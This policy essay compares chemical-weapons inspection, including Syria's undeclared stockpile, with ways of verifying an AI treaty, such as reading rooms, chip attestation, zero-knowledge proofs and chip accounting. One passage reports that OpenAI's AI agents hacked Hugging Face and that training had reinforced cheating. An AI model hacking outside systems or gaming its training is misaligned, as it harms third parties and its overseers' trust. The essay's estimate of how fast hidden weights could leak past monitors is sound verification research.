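David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, for example by burdening smaller competitors. Opponents of the chemical treaty made a similar charge. Helms quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had testified that large companies' skill in dealing with governments is a barrier to smaller ones.

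Whether the charge is fair depends largely on who has to comply. A training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours on Nvidia B300s. At a rental price of $4 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $110 million, so even a $500,000 inspection would add less than 0.5%. A developer that can afford such a run can afford the inspection, and smaller developers would not need one. The charge would be much stronger if the threshold stayed fixed while computing became cheaper, or if the largest companies helped write secret rules that others later had to follow. The August framework deserves criticism for the second reason.

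### Which motives carry over

AI companies share the chemical industry's wish for equal burdens. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. Sofi (2026) reports in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* that the company said such promises do not work unless competitors make them too. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A treaty that covered Chinese developers would remove much of that objection. The White House accord does not remove it, because all six companies in it are American.

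AI companies also want to influence the rules, and the August meeting suggests that they can. Outside testing may reassure their customers, but reputation is a weaker motive for them than it was for chemical manufacturers, who risked looking like defenders of poison gas if they refused inspection.

The biggest difference is that chemical companies supported a ban on something they no longer made, while AI developers would have to open up the work on which their business depends. Inspectors might also find grounds to delay or stop that work. A chemical plant in the treaty's catch-all category can be inspected for at most 24 hours at a time. Evaluators who stayed at a laboratory all year, or a 90-day wait between models, would burden a developer far more.

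Most frontier developers also resemble Dixie Chemical more than Dow, because their main advantage is training methods that no competitor can license. Their weights resemble a drug company's production strain, since a thief with one copy has the whole product. Developers that publish their weights, as DeepSeek does, have less to lose from such theft, though they may still want to protect their data and methods.

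No country yet faces a trade penalty for staying outside an AI agreement. Governments could create one by letting members sell advanced chips, or rent them out in foreign data centres, only to other members. This would affect AI developers far more than the chemical trade rules affected Dow, because developers cannot train a frontier model without such chips. But the United States already restricts China's access to them, so China would gain from joining only if the United States relaxed those restrictions for members. American chemical companies similarly hoped that the chemical weapons treaty would loosen export controls.

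A trade penalty would also work only if the treaty could take effect without the country it was meant to persuade. The chemical treaty could start without the United States, but an AI treaty without the United States or China would leave out many of the leading developers. A trade penalty might bring in smaller countries that buy chips or host data centres. The United States and China would have to join for other reasons, probably fear of each other's models or of losing control of their own.

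### A trial inspection of a training site

Governments can hold a trial inspection without a treaty. One of the six companies in the accord could offer a data centre and a training run, and the organisers could borrow inspectors from friendly governments. Later trials could include Chinese inspectors and a Chinese site.

The trial should first test whether inspectors can detect cheating. The organisers could hide an undeclared run on about 1% of the chips without telling the inspectors. With 300 random checks, inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching such a run if no check missed the evidence. The trial would show how often real checks miss it.

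It should also measure how much an inspection disrupts a site's work. At $4 per chip-hour, stopping a site with 100,000 B300s for one hour costs $400,000, close to the top of the Pentagon's estimate for an entire chemical inspection. Inspectors would need to know which checks they could make without stopping the chips, and how long it would take to rerun part of the training on separate machines.

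To find out what secrets had leaked, the organisers of a trial inspection could ask the inspectors to write down everything they had learned about the model, its data and the training method. Engineers from the host company could then judge what a competitor would pay for that information. If the inspectors had learned too much, the organisers could change the procedure and try again.

According to Tucker's *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002), British officials concluded from trial challenge inspections at government sites that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. They also found that inspectors grew suspicious when hosts seemed too helpful. Tucker warns that trials in several countries used teams of only about ten people, while a real challenge inspection of a major site might need many more. Trials of AI inspections could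 mislead in the same way if they used one small cluster and a handful of experts, so at least one should take place at a full-size data centre during a real training run.

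## Protecting secrets while inspectors are on site

An inspector who sees enough of a site to judge whether its owner is complying usually sees other things too. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this helps explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley explains in *Proving the Negative* (2026), the access a state needs to check whether a rival is keeping its word can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. States have some reason to fear this. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for intercepting Iraqi military communications.

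Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, compare technologies by two measures: how easily an outsider can distinguish a weapon from its civilian relatives, and how much civilian industry depends on the same technology. Missile silos are easy to recognise and have no civilian use. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may hold trade secrets that have nothing to do with weapons. Daley places training clusters somewhere between the two, and chemical plants belong there as well:

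| Technology | Can an outsider recognise the military use? | Ties to civilian industry |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Easily | Almost none |
| Chemical plants | Often, with a sample | Close |
| Training clusters | The cluster is easy to recognise, but its purpose is not | Close |
| Biotechnology | With difficulty | Close |

To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they were and what they were computing. Daley points out that the answers would also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

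### What chemical inspectors may see

One of the Convention's three annexes, the Confidentiality Annex, deals only with secrets. It requires the OPCW to collect no more information than it needs, and each state decides which of its own information counts as confidential. The Secretariat sorts confidential material into three grades and shows it only to staff who need it for their work. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the OPCW. Photographs and plans that they need only at one plant can stay locked up there.

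In a facility agreement, the state and the OPCW set out in writing which areas, equipment and records inspectors will see at a single site and where they will take samples. Schedule 1 facilities must have such an agreement and Schedule 2 sites normally do, while other plants get one only if the host state asks. The main advantage of these agreements is that the two sides negotiate access months before inspectors arrive.

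Managed access deals with whatever the two sides did not settle beforehand. Under the treaty's rules for challenge inspections, the host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a set number of buildings or rooms and see only those. If ten of 40 similar rooms held banned equipment, a random choice of five would include at least one of them 78% of the time. If only one room did, the chance would be 12.5%.

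The host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed off has nothing to do with the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

The instrument that inspectors use for chemical analysis can identify most of the ingredients in a sample, including ones that a company wants to keep secret. Analysing the sample on site keeps it out of foreign laboratories, but the inspectors still see the result. The OPCW's software therefore has a blinded mode, which compares the result with a library of listed chemicals and their close relatives and displays only the matches. If a match appears, the inspectors may have to look at the underlying data to rule out a false alarm. A blinded instrument also misses any agent that isn't in its library, as the Novichok agents once weren't.

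Nuclear physicists call a device of this kind an information barrier, and would like to use one to confirm that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that someone must then check the barrier itself, since a hidden function could falsify the answer or leak the data. The paper proposes measuring the warhead through a physical mask whose composition the inspectors do not know. They could compare the result with that of a reference copy measured through the same mask, but could not work out the design. AI inspectors face the same choice between trusting a device and finding a method that doesn't require trust.

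### Leaks from the OPCW

No company is publicly known to have lost a trade secret through an OPCW inspection. That is only moderately reassuring, because a company might never learn how a competitor obtained its process. The known security incidents involve politics rather than trade secrets. In April 2018, while the OPCW was working on the Salisbury case, Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

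In 2019 someone leaked an internal engineering assessment that contradicted the OPCW's findings about a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. An investigation for the OPCW concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. Their supporters called them whistleblowers, a label the Director-General rejected. Confidentiality rules that protect a company's recipes also cover disagreements among inspectors, so an AI inspectorate would need a proper way for its staff to record dissent.

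A special commission can settle disputes between a state and the OPCW over breaches of confidentiality. But under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a secret could not claim compensation from it. AI developers would probably want better terms, since one copy of their weights may be worth billions of dollars.

### A reading room with no way out for data

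Under managed access, a chemical plant can log off its computers and still show inspectors the tanks and pipes. A data centre can also log off its computers while inspectors count chips, but the evidence about a training run is on those computers. The nearest equivalent for a training run is a room where inspectors read the code, logs and data on the developer's machines, with no outside connection, and take away only an agreed summary.

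Inspectors in such a room could examine almost any claim that the records bear on. But they could also remember what they read, and a valuable training method may take only a few sentences to explain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the chemical inspectors' right to question staff as a precedent for AI, but interviews carry the same risk, since an engineer who explains an odd log entry may give away the method behind it.

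*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises a proposal from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, to have outside evaluators examine training runs. They would have three levels of access: to checkpoints, to training data and the model's attempts at tasks, and to records of how the developer responded to warning signs. They would need to read large amounts of the model's written reasoning, and a competitor could learn a good deal from it. Apollo would keep this material on the developer's machines and limit how much data could leave them.

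Reading rooms already work at frontier scale, if the developer agrees. In summer 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen during training, although OpenAI's analysis found that a training run had reinforced cheating. Unlike the host of a chemical weapons inspection under managed access, OpenAI had no duty to offer another way of answering that question.

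Software could replace the human reader. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes an auditing system that would release only what both sides had agreed to disclose. Its evidence would come from devices on the network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a version in which these devices would hash and timestamp all traffic in and out of the data centre, and the developer would later have to show that its declared work produced that traffic. The hashes would not disclose the contents, but the volume and timing of the traffic would still reveal something about the work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) argues that engineers could quickly fit such a system to existing data centres, but it is a working paper that invites other researchers' criticism of the design.

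### Chips that sign for their software

Some chips can produce a signed record of the software they run, a feature called hardware attestation. Such a chip holds a secret key installed at the factory, encrypts its memory and signs a hash of the code it loads. Anyone who trusts the key can then confirm that an agreed program ran, without seeing the data.

In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used attestation to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Google wanted to keep the weights secret, and AVERI wanted to do the same for its questions, because a developer that has seen a test can train a model to pass it. Both sides approved the software. The encrypted weights and questions went into a sealed part of Google's cloud, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, encryption increased the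 computing needed by less than 5%, and the legal agreements and code review were the larger expense.

The test still required trust in Google, because AVERI could not inspect all of the code and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. The model also fitted on one chip, whereas a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that developers could soon build on today's commercial attestation, but that securing it against a government with physical access to the chips requires more research. China would also object because an American company designs most of the chips and would control the keys.

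### Repeating part of a run on neutral ground

An inspector who reruns part of the training to verify a checkpoint needs a computer that holds the code, the data and the weights, which are the secrets the developer most wants to protect. Shavit, whose plan for recording chip activity includes this check, suggested running it on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. If the operators erased the machines afterwards, the inspectors would learn only whether the results matched.

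It is hard to decide who should build and guard the cluster. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* considers three arrangements: the developer could repeat the work inside an enclosure that the inspectors control, the inspectors could repeat it inside one that the developer controls, or the developer could supply a cryptographic proof. Whichever side controls an enclosure, the other still has to worry about hidden transmitters or altered machines.

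The same paper applies the check to data centres that serve customers. Inspectors record the encrypted traffic and pick outputs at random, and the developer must show that permitted work would have produced them. Whatever that work cannot predict could be a hidden message. Suppose that a site sends out ten million word fragments a second, and that repeating the declared work predicts each one with 99.9% probability. The unexplained information amounts to:

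10^7 × −log₂(0.999) ≈ 14,400 bits a second

At that rate, smuggling a hidden two-terabyte model out of the building would take about 35 years. A model with 32 billion weights, compressed to 16 gigabytes, would take a little over 100 days. The method could therefore keep a very large model inside a site for a long time, but a small one would get out.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports a way to correct for rounding differences between chips. With this method, training repeated exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, but the largest model had only 117 million weights. Repeating a small sample of a frontier run would be affordable, but the United States and China have no cluster that both trust.

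### Proofs that reveal only the answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation was correct without revealing what went into it. The developer first publishes a commitment, which, like a hash, fixes the weights without disclosing them. The developer can then prove that the committed model produced a particular answer. The inspector checks the proof mathematically, without having to trust the developer's chips.

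These proofs used to require far too much computing. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best ones were still thousands of times slower than ordinary use of a model. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype with an overhead of 70 to 95 times (Pogorelec, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). At that overhead, a company that proved one answer in every 10,000 would need less than 1% more computing. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

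FlashProve shows which model gave an answer, but not how the developer trained that model. Inspectors could use it to confirm that a company was serving the model that outsiders had tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants also considered this use feasible with current methods.

Proofs of training are further from practical use. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a proof system for training that is meant to add less than 10% to the cost. Earlier systems covered only light fine-tuning or the use of finished models, and only for models of up to about 13 billion weights.

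The target is demanding because a high overhead would make proofs of training impractical. If they had the 95-fold overhead at the top of FlashProve's range, proving 1% of a run would take almost as much computing as the run itself, and proving all of a 100-day run on the same chips would take 26 years. Even a proof that took little computing would cover only the run that the developer chose to prove, so inspectors would still have to count chips and look for other runs.

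### METR at Anthropic

The closest real case so far relied on people whom both the company and the public were willing to trust. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive.

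Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

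METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. It had also kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

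The access still revealed something that Anthropic had not published. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In a private version that METR read, the company was less certain and thought it plausible that the overall speedup was more than twofold, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

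An AI treaty could copy METR's right to report redactions. Inspectors would state what the host had withheld and whether it affected their conclusion. If the host's refusal left the main question unanswered, the treaty's council could treat it as a compliance problem. The rest of METR's arrangement would be harder to copy. After the Salisbury attack, the OPCW published a short summary and gave governments a fuller, classified report. If an AI treaty did the same, the governments receiving the full report would include China, whose companies Anthropic least wants to help. China would also have little reason to accept an American nonprofit's word about evidence that Chinese officials could not see.

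### When better analysis means better spying

Satellites, sensors and automated analysis let states check more while entering fewer buildings, but Daley argues that they can also make secrets harder to protect. An analyst can use software that can detect a hidden training run to infer secrets from harmless-looking compliance data, especially by combining the data with satellite images, power use, hiring and publications. A rival can also store the data and study it later with better AI.

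Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a lot if inspectors ask often enough. Suppose an instrument reports only whether a run above the threshold is in progress. Quarterly reports would give a rival four answers a year, but hourly reports would show to within an hour when each large run starts and stops, and so how fast the laboratory works.

Daley expects a feedback loop in which a state that fears such conclusions restricts the data it provides, and the other side, now less certain, wants more access. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then present any remaining doubt as proof that it can't be verified. Daley compares this with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not seismologists' calculations, and the treaty signed that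 year left out underground tests.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that each monitoring method should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The inspectorate would test each instrument before installing it to see what it leaks when inspectors query it repeatedly or combine its outputs with other data. Daley cites work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced such leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but cautions that this does not show a whole regime could withstand a hostile state.

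*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would give governments far more information. Its technical body would share everything it receives or produces with both the United States and China, so that each could reach its own verdict without trusting anyone else to filter the information. But both governments would also get every secret the inspectors collected, and developers would fight hard to keep inspectors from collecting any.

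Baker is more hopeful than Daley, provided engineers develop secure ways to inspect chips without exposing what is on them. Nearly all states have disclosed where their civilian nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based nuclear weapons. This is a good precedent for disclosing where data centres are, but a weaker one for disclosing what happens inside them. Unlike a missile's location, a detailed training log might well help a rival improve its own technology.

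A developer could limit the damage by reporting its compute in broad bands instead of exact figures, as the chemical industry does in its own reporting. Instruments could keep detailed records sealed at the site, sending nothing while the work matched the declared plan and raising an alarm at once if it didn't. The inspectorate would get its warning in time, and otherwise a rival would learn only that the developer was following its plan.

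## Finding what was never declared: the Syrian case

Instruments in a data centre can only monitor that data centre. A government that wants to cheat can leave a site off its declaration, and then inspectors have no reason to go there. Syria did this under the Chemical Weapons Convention from 2013 until its government fell in December 2024.

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it omits nothing it should include. Inspectors test correctness by visiting declared sites and comparing what they find with the paperwork. They cannot test completeness this way, because any missing items are somewhere else. They can prove a declaration incomplete by finding one hidden bomb, but they cannot prove it complete, however many visits turn up nothing.

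### Joining under threat of air strikes

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Estimates of deaths range from 281 to 1,729, according to van Ham and colleagues. The United States blamed President Bashar al-Assad's forces and threatened air strikes. His government denied responsibility and accused the rebels it was fighting. In September the United States and Russia agreed that Syria would hand over its chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Convention to avert the strikes, as L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* recounts.

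The treaty took effect for Syria on 14 October 2013. The treaty's original deadlines for destroying weapons had passed, so the Executive Council wrote special terms for Syria, and the UN Security Council made them binding. The terms allowed other members to name additional sites for inspection. This gave those members less need for a formal challenge inspection, and none requested one.

Syria declared roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and, according to the Associated Press (2026), claimed to have chemical weapons at 26 locations. Much of the tonnage was sarin ingredients, which Syrian forces kept separate and would mix shortly before use.

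Destroying all this during a civil war was too dangerous, so Syrian lorries took most of it to the port of Latakia, and Danish and Norwegian ships carried it away. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea, and plants in Europe and the United States destroyed most of the rest. The last shipment left Syria on 23 June 2014, several months late. Inspectors could not reach every site safely. At one site in the Aleppo area, Syrian staff filmed the buildings with sealed cameras that recorded their own location, and the inspectors studied the footage.

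The operation dealt with everything Syria had declared. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, and none of the declared chemicals removed in 2014 remain, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025). The OPCW won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2013, before the first shipment of chemicals left Syria.

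### Doubts about the declaration

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to question Syrian officials about errors and omissions in Syria's declaration. The team compared samples, interviews and documents with one another and with the declaration to find contradictions.

Samples gave the clearest results. Workers can empty a building and still leave traces of nerve agent or its breakdown products in drains, concrete and soil. If a laboratory finds such traces where a state has declared no work with that agent, the declaration is wrong. Syria had declared that one of its weapons factories was never used, but the team's evidence indicated that workers there had made nerve agent or loaded it into weapons.

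Interviews and documents helped inspectors work out quantities. A former production manager might remember how many batches the plant made in a year, and inspectors could compare that number with purchase records and the amount of agent Syria had declared. But the people they interviewed still worked for the government whose declaration was in doubt, and officials supplied few original records. Starting in 2021, Syria also blocked a round of talks for more than two years by refusing a visa to one of the team's experts.

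Syria amended its declaration several times without removing the doubts. The Secretariat raised 26 issues and had settled only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might have hidden or that inspectors could not verify. A sample could show that nerve agent had once been in a building, but not how much or where it had gone.

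### Who used the weapons

Chlorine attacks continued after Syria joined the treaty, and sarin attacks resumed in 2017. The sarin attacks suggested that Syria's declaration had been incomplete, because a government that had given up all its sarin ingredients in 2014 could not have used sarin three years later unless it had made more. The chlorine attacks were weaker evidence, since Syria could lawfully own chlorine for treating water.

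Governments created one body after another to investigate, each with a different task:

| Body | Period | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration Assessment Team | 2014–2025 | Whether Syria's declaration was accurate and complete |
| Fact-Finding Mission | From 2014 | Whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who |
| UN-OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism | 2015–2017 | Who was responsible |
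| Investigation and Identification Team | From 2019 | Who was responsible, in cases on which the joint body had not reported |

The joint body blamed Syrian government forces for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard gas. In October 2017 it also held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Part of its evidence was that impurities in the sarin matched those in laboratory samples of the sarin ingredients Syria had surrendered in 2014 during the disarmament operation.

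Russia, Assad's ally, objected that the investigators had not visited the town and had relied on samples that other people collected. This was a weakness, because nobody could fully document who had handled the samples before they reached a laboratory. But samples that the Syrian government itself handed over also tested positive for sarin. Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint body's mandate in the Security Council, and the body shut down in November 2017.

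No member has a veto at the OPCW, and in June 2018 its members voted to let the organisation name perpetrators itself. The new Investigation and Identification Team started work a year later. Its first report, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017 and chlorine in a third, which hit a hospital (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). Abdulghany heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, which documents abuses in the war. The team was still working through old cases when the OPCW (2026) published its fifth report, on an attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016.

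Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Assad's government refused to cooperate with the new team, so the team had to work without access to Syrian bases or commanders.

### Losing the vote

In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to meet three demands. Syria had to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and settle every open question about its original declaration. The decision passed with 29 votes, one more than the two-thirds majority required, but Syria met none of the demands.

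In April 2021 the Conference of the States Parties voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies. Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and all its duties under the treaty remained. Newsday reported that no member had faced this sanction before.

The suspension, which L'Orient Today called largely symbolic, did not produce the missing weapons. Assad's government had still not met any of the three demands when it fell more than three years later. It had been willing to use sarin while inspectors were questioning it, so it had little reason to disclose what it had hidden in return for a vote in The Hague.

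### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new authorities recognised all of the OPCW's mandates in Syria, and OPCW teams began visiting sites in March 2025. Besides the 26 declared locations, the Secretariat had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme, including airfields, military bases and research centres.

The new government could give inspectors access, but its officials told the OPCW that they lacked the knowledge to identify which parts of the programme Assad had failed to declare. By late November 2025, inspectors had visited 19 locations, 15 of them undeclared. They had found at least two undeclared places that Syria might have to declare, but no hidden bombs.

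The search began to yield more in 2026. Syrian officials handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in January and three more boxes, with over 7,500 pages, in March. Inspectors had also found decaying buried barrels. Laboratories detected a chemical warfare agent in samples taken in August 2025, and a second agent in four more samples from January 2026. The team left Syria on 17 March, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and returned only when the region was calmer.

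In May inspectors visited several undeclared locations near the northern coast and in central Syria. The OPCW announced that they had found hidden bombs and rockets, chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Statement's *OPCW Finds Undeclared Chemical Weapons in Syria* (2026) put the number of munitions at more than 70. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reported that some of the bombs were the same type as those dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and that the rockets were the type that hit Ghouta.

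Inspectors also found hexamine, an additive that helps stabilise sarin during production. SNHR, Abdulghany's organisation, considers this important because investigators had earlier used hexamine to link sarin attacks to the Syrian government.

At a Security Council meeting in June, Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame for the newly found material and claimed that the organisation had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. By September, Russia and China were praising Syria's progress in destroying the weapons.

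On 15 June Syria amended the declaration it had inherited. It added a production facility, two storage facilities, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and empty chemical munitions, according to *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), an article from Syria's state news agency.

The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. Qatar proposed the decision and 66 other members co-sponsored it, according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). Syria was originally supposed to meet all three of the 2020 demands first, and it had not done so. In November 2025, however, members had authorised the Council to restore the rights on the basis of progress. As Abdulghany points out, 19 of the 26 issues were still open ten days before the decision.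 On 9 July the Council also approved arrangements to verify stored weapons at two sites and destroy those at one of them, Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus.

In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian munitions they had seen destroyed since 2014. The OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the annual conference in November that Syria had made "important progress", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). At the same conference Syria's emergencies minister announced that a first chemical missile had been destroyed under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's report for the state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

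### What is still missing

The 2026 finds show that Assad's declaration was incomplete, but they do not account for everything he may have hidden. Syria declared the newly found munitions as empty, and the Secretariat also still has questions about large quantities of the agents that would have filled such weapons. Syria may have used those agents in attacks, destroyed them in secret, let them decay or left them at a site that nobody has visited.

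Syria's foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, said in October that his government had given the OPCW more than 100,000 documents, but that mines, damaged sites and records the old regime had hidden or destroyed were slowing the work (Xinhua, *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي*, 2026). After Assad fell, Israel bombed chemical weapons sites to keep their contents from extremists, and the strikes may have buried evidence. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not believe Syria will ever have "a 100-percent accurate declaration".

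Even a cooperative government can lose track of what it finds. Syria told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders in the Aleppo area, but the cylinders then disappeared. The Syrian army opened an investigation, which was still under way in May.

For more than ten years, inspectors could show that Syria's declaration was wrong but could not find the hidden weapons. Their equipment for analysing samples was good enough throughout. After December 2024, they gained free access to suspected sites, the old government's files and former staff who no longer had to protect Assad.

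### From hidden bombs to hidden computing

A government could hide an AI data centre as Syria hid its bombs. Routine checks at its declared centres would not reveal an undeclared one 200 kilometres away.

Chemical traces and sarin attacks exposed Syria's false declaration, but AI inspectors would have no similar evidence. A model trained in secret may never appear in public. If it does, an outsider may not be able to tell where it was trained or how much compute the training used.

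AI chips are easier to trace than Syrian bombs were. Syria could make its own munitions from metal and common chemicals, while only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. An inspectorate could therefore start at the factory and follow the chips to their buyers.

Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. They argue that such a search may fail. Developers are also getting better at training one model across many sites, so there may be no single large building to find.

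### A balance sheet for chips

Chip accounting works like a shopkeeper's stock check. An inspectorate calculates how many chips a country should have and compares the result with the number its inspectors count:

chips at the start + deliveries − exports − scrapped chips = chips that should be there

Each figure has a margin of error. Take a country that should have five million AI chips, with these invented but plausible figures:

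| Item | Chips | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| In the country when the treaty begins | 3,600,000 | 216,000 (6%) |
| Delivered since then | +1,900,000 | 9,500 (0.5%) |
| Exported | −200,000 | 1,000 (0.5%) |
| Scrapped | −300,000 | 24,000 (8%) |
| Should be in the country | 5,000,000 | about 250,000 (5%) |

If all the errors are in the same direction, inspectors could count 4.75 million chips, 250,000 too few, and still not be able to say that any were missing. A training run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, takes about 29,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips for 100 days. The 250,000 unexplained chips could do eight such runs at once.

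To rule out even one hidden run, the inspectorate would need far better accounts:

| Hidden run to rule out (100 days) | Chips needed | Largest acceptable error in five million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations on H200s | 29,000 | 0.58% |
| 10^26 operations on B300s | 11,600 | 0.23% |
| 10^25 operations on B300s | 1,160 | 0.023% |

The last row, which corresponds to the EU's threshold, is probably unattainable for any national inventory. Chips break, change hands and sit in warehouses, so a bookkeeping error as small as one in 4,000 would be remarkable.

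Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from chips that were already in the country when the treaty began. Nobody had to register them when they were sold, and some may have passed through resellers or smugglers. Inspectors have much better information about new deliveries, because they can check the manufacturer's records against the buyer's. The accounts therefore improve as owners replace old chips with registered ones. If inspectors also watch owners scrap the old chips, an error of 0.5% would leave 25,000 chips unexplained once registered deliveries make up the whole stock. That is just too few for the run on H200s, but more than twice as many as a run on B300s needs.

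The improvement would take years, and developers would keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. A hidden stock of ageing chips could therefore stay useful for longer than expected from the hardware alone. Governments could reduce the problem by registering chip sales before they agree on a treaty, since every unregistered sale adds to the uncertainty about how many chips exist when the treaty begins.

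The accounts would also have to cover the whole world, because a country's own figures might balance while its government rented undeclared chips abroad. The inspectorate would need to add up every factory's output and every member's stock, and treat deliveries to countries outside the treaty as a possible source of hidden computing.

### Keeping track of a chip after delivery

Once inspectors have counted the chips at a site, they need to know that the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras as a simple method that governments could use immediately if they granted inspectors access. The sealed cameras used near Aleppo are a modest precedent, though they recorded a single visit and a data centre would need cameras running all year.

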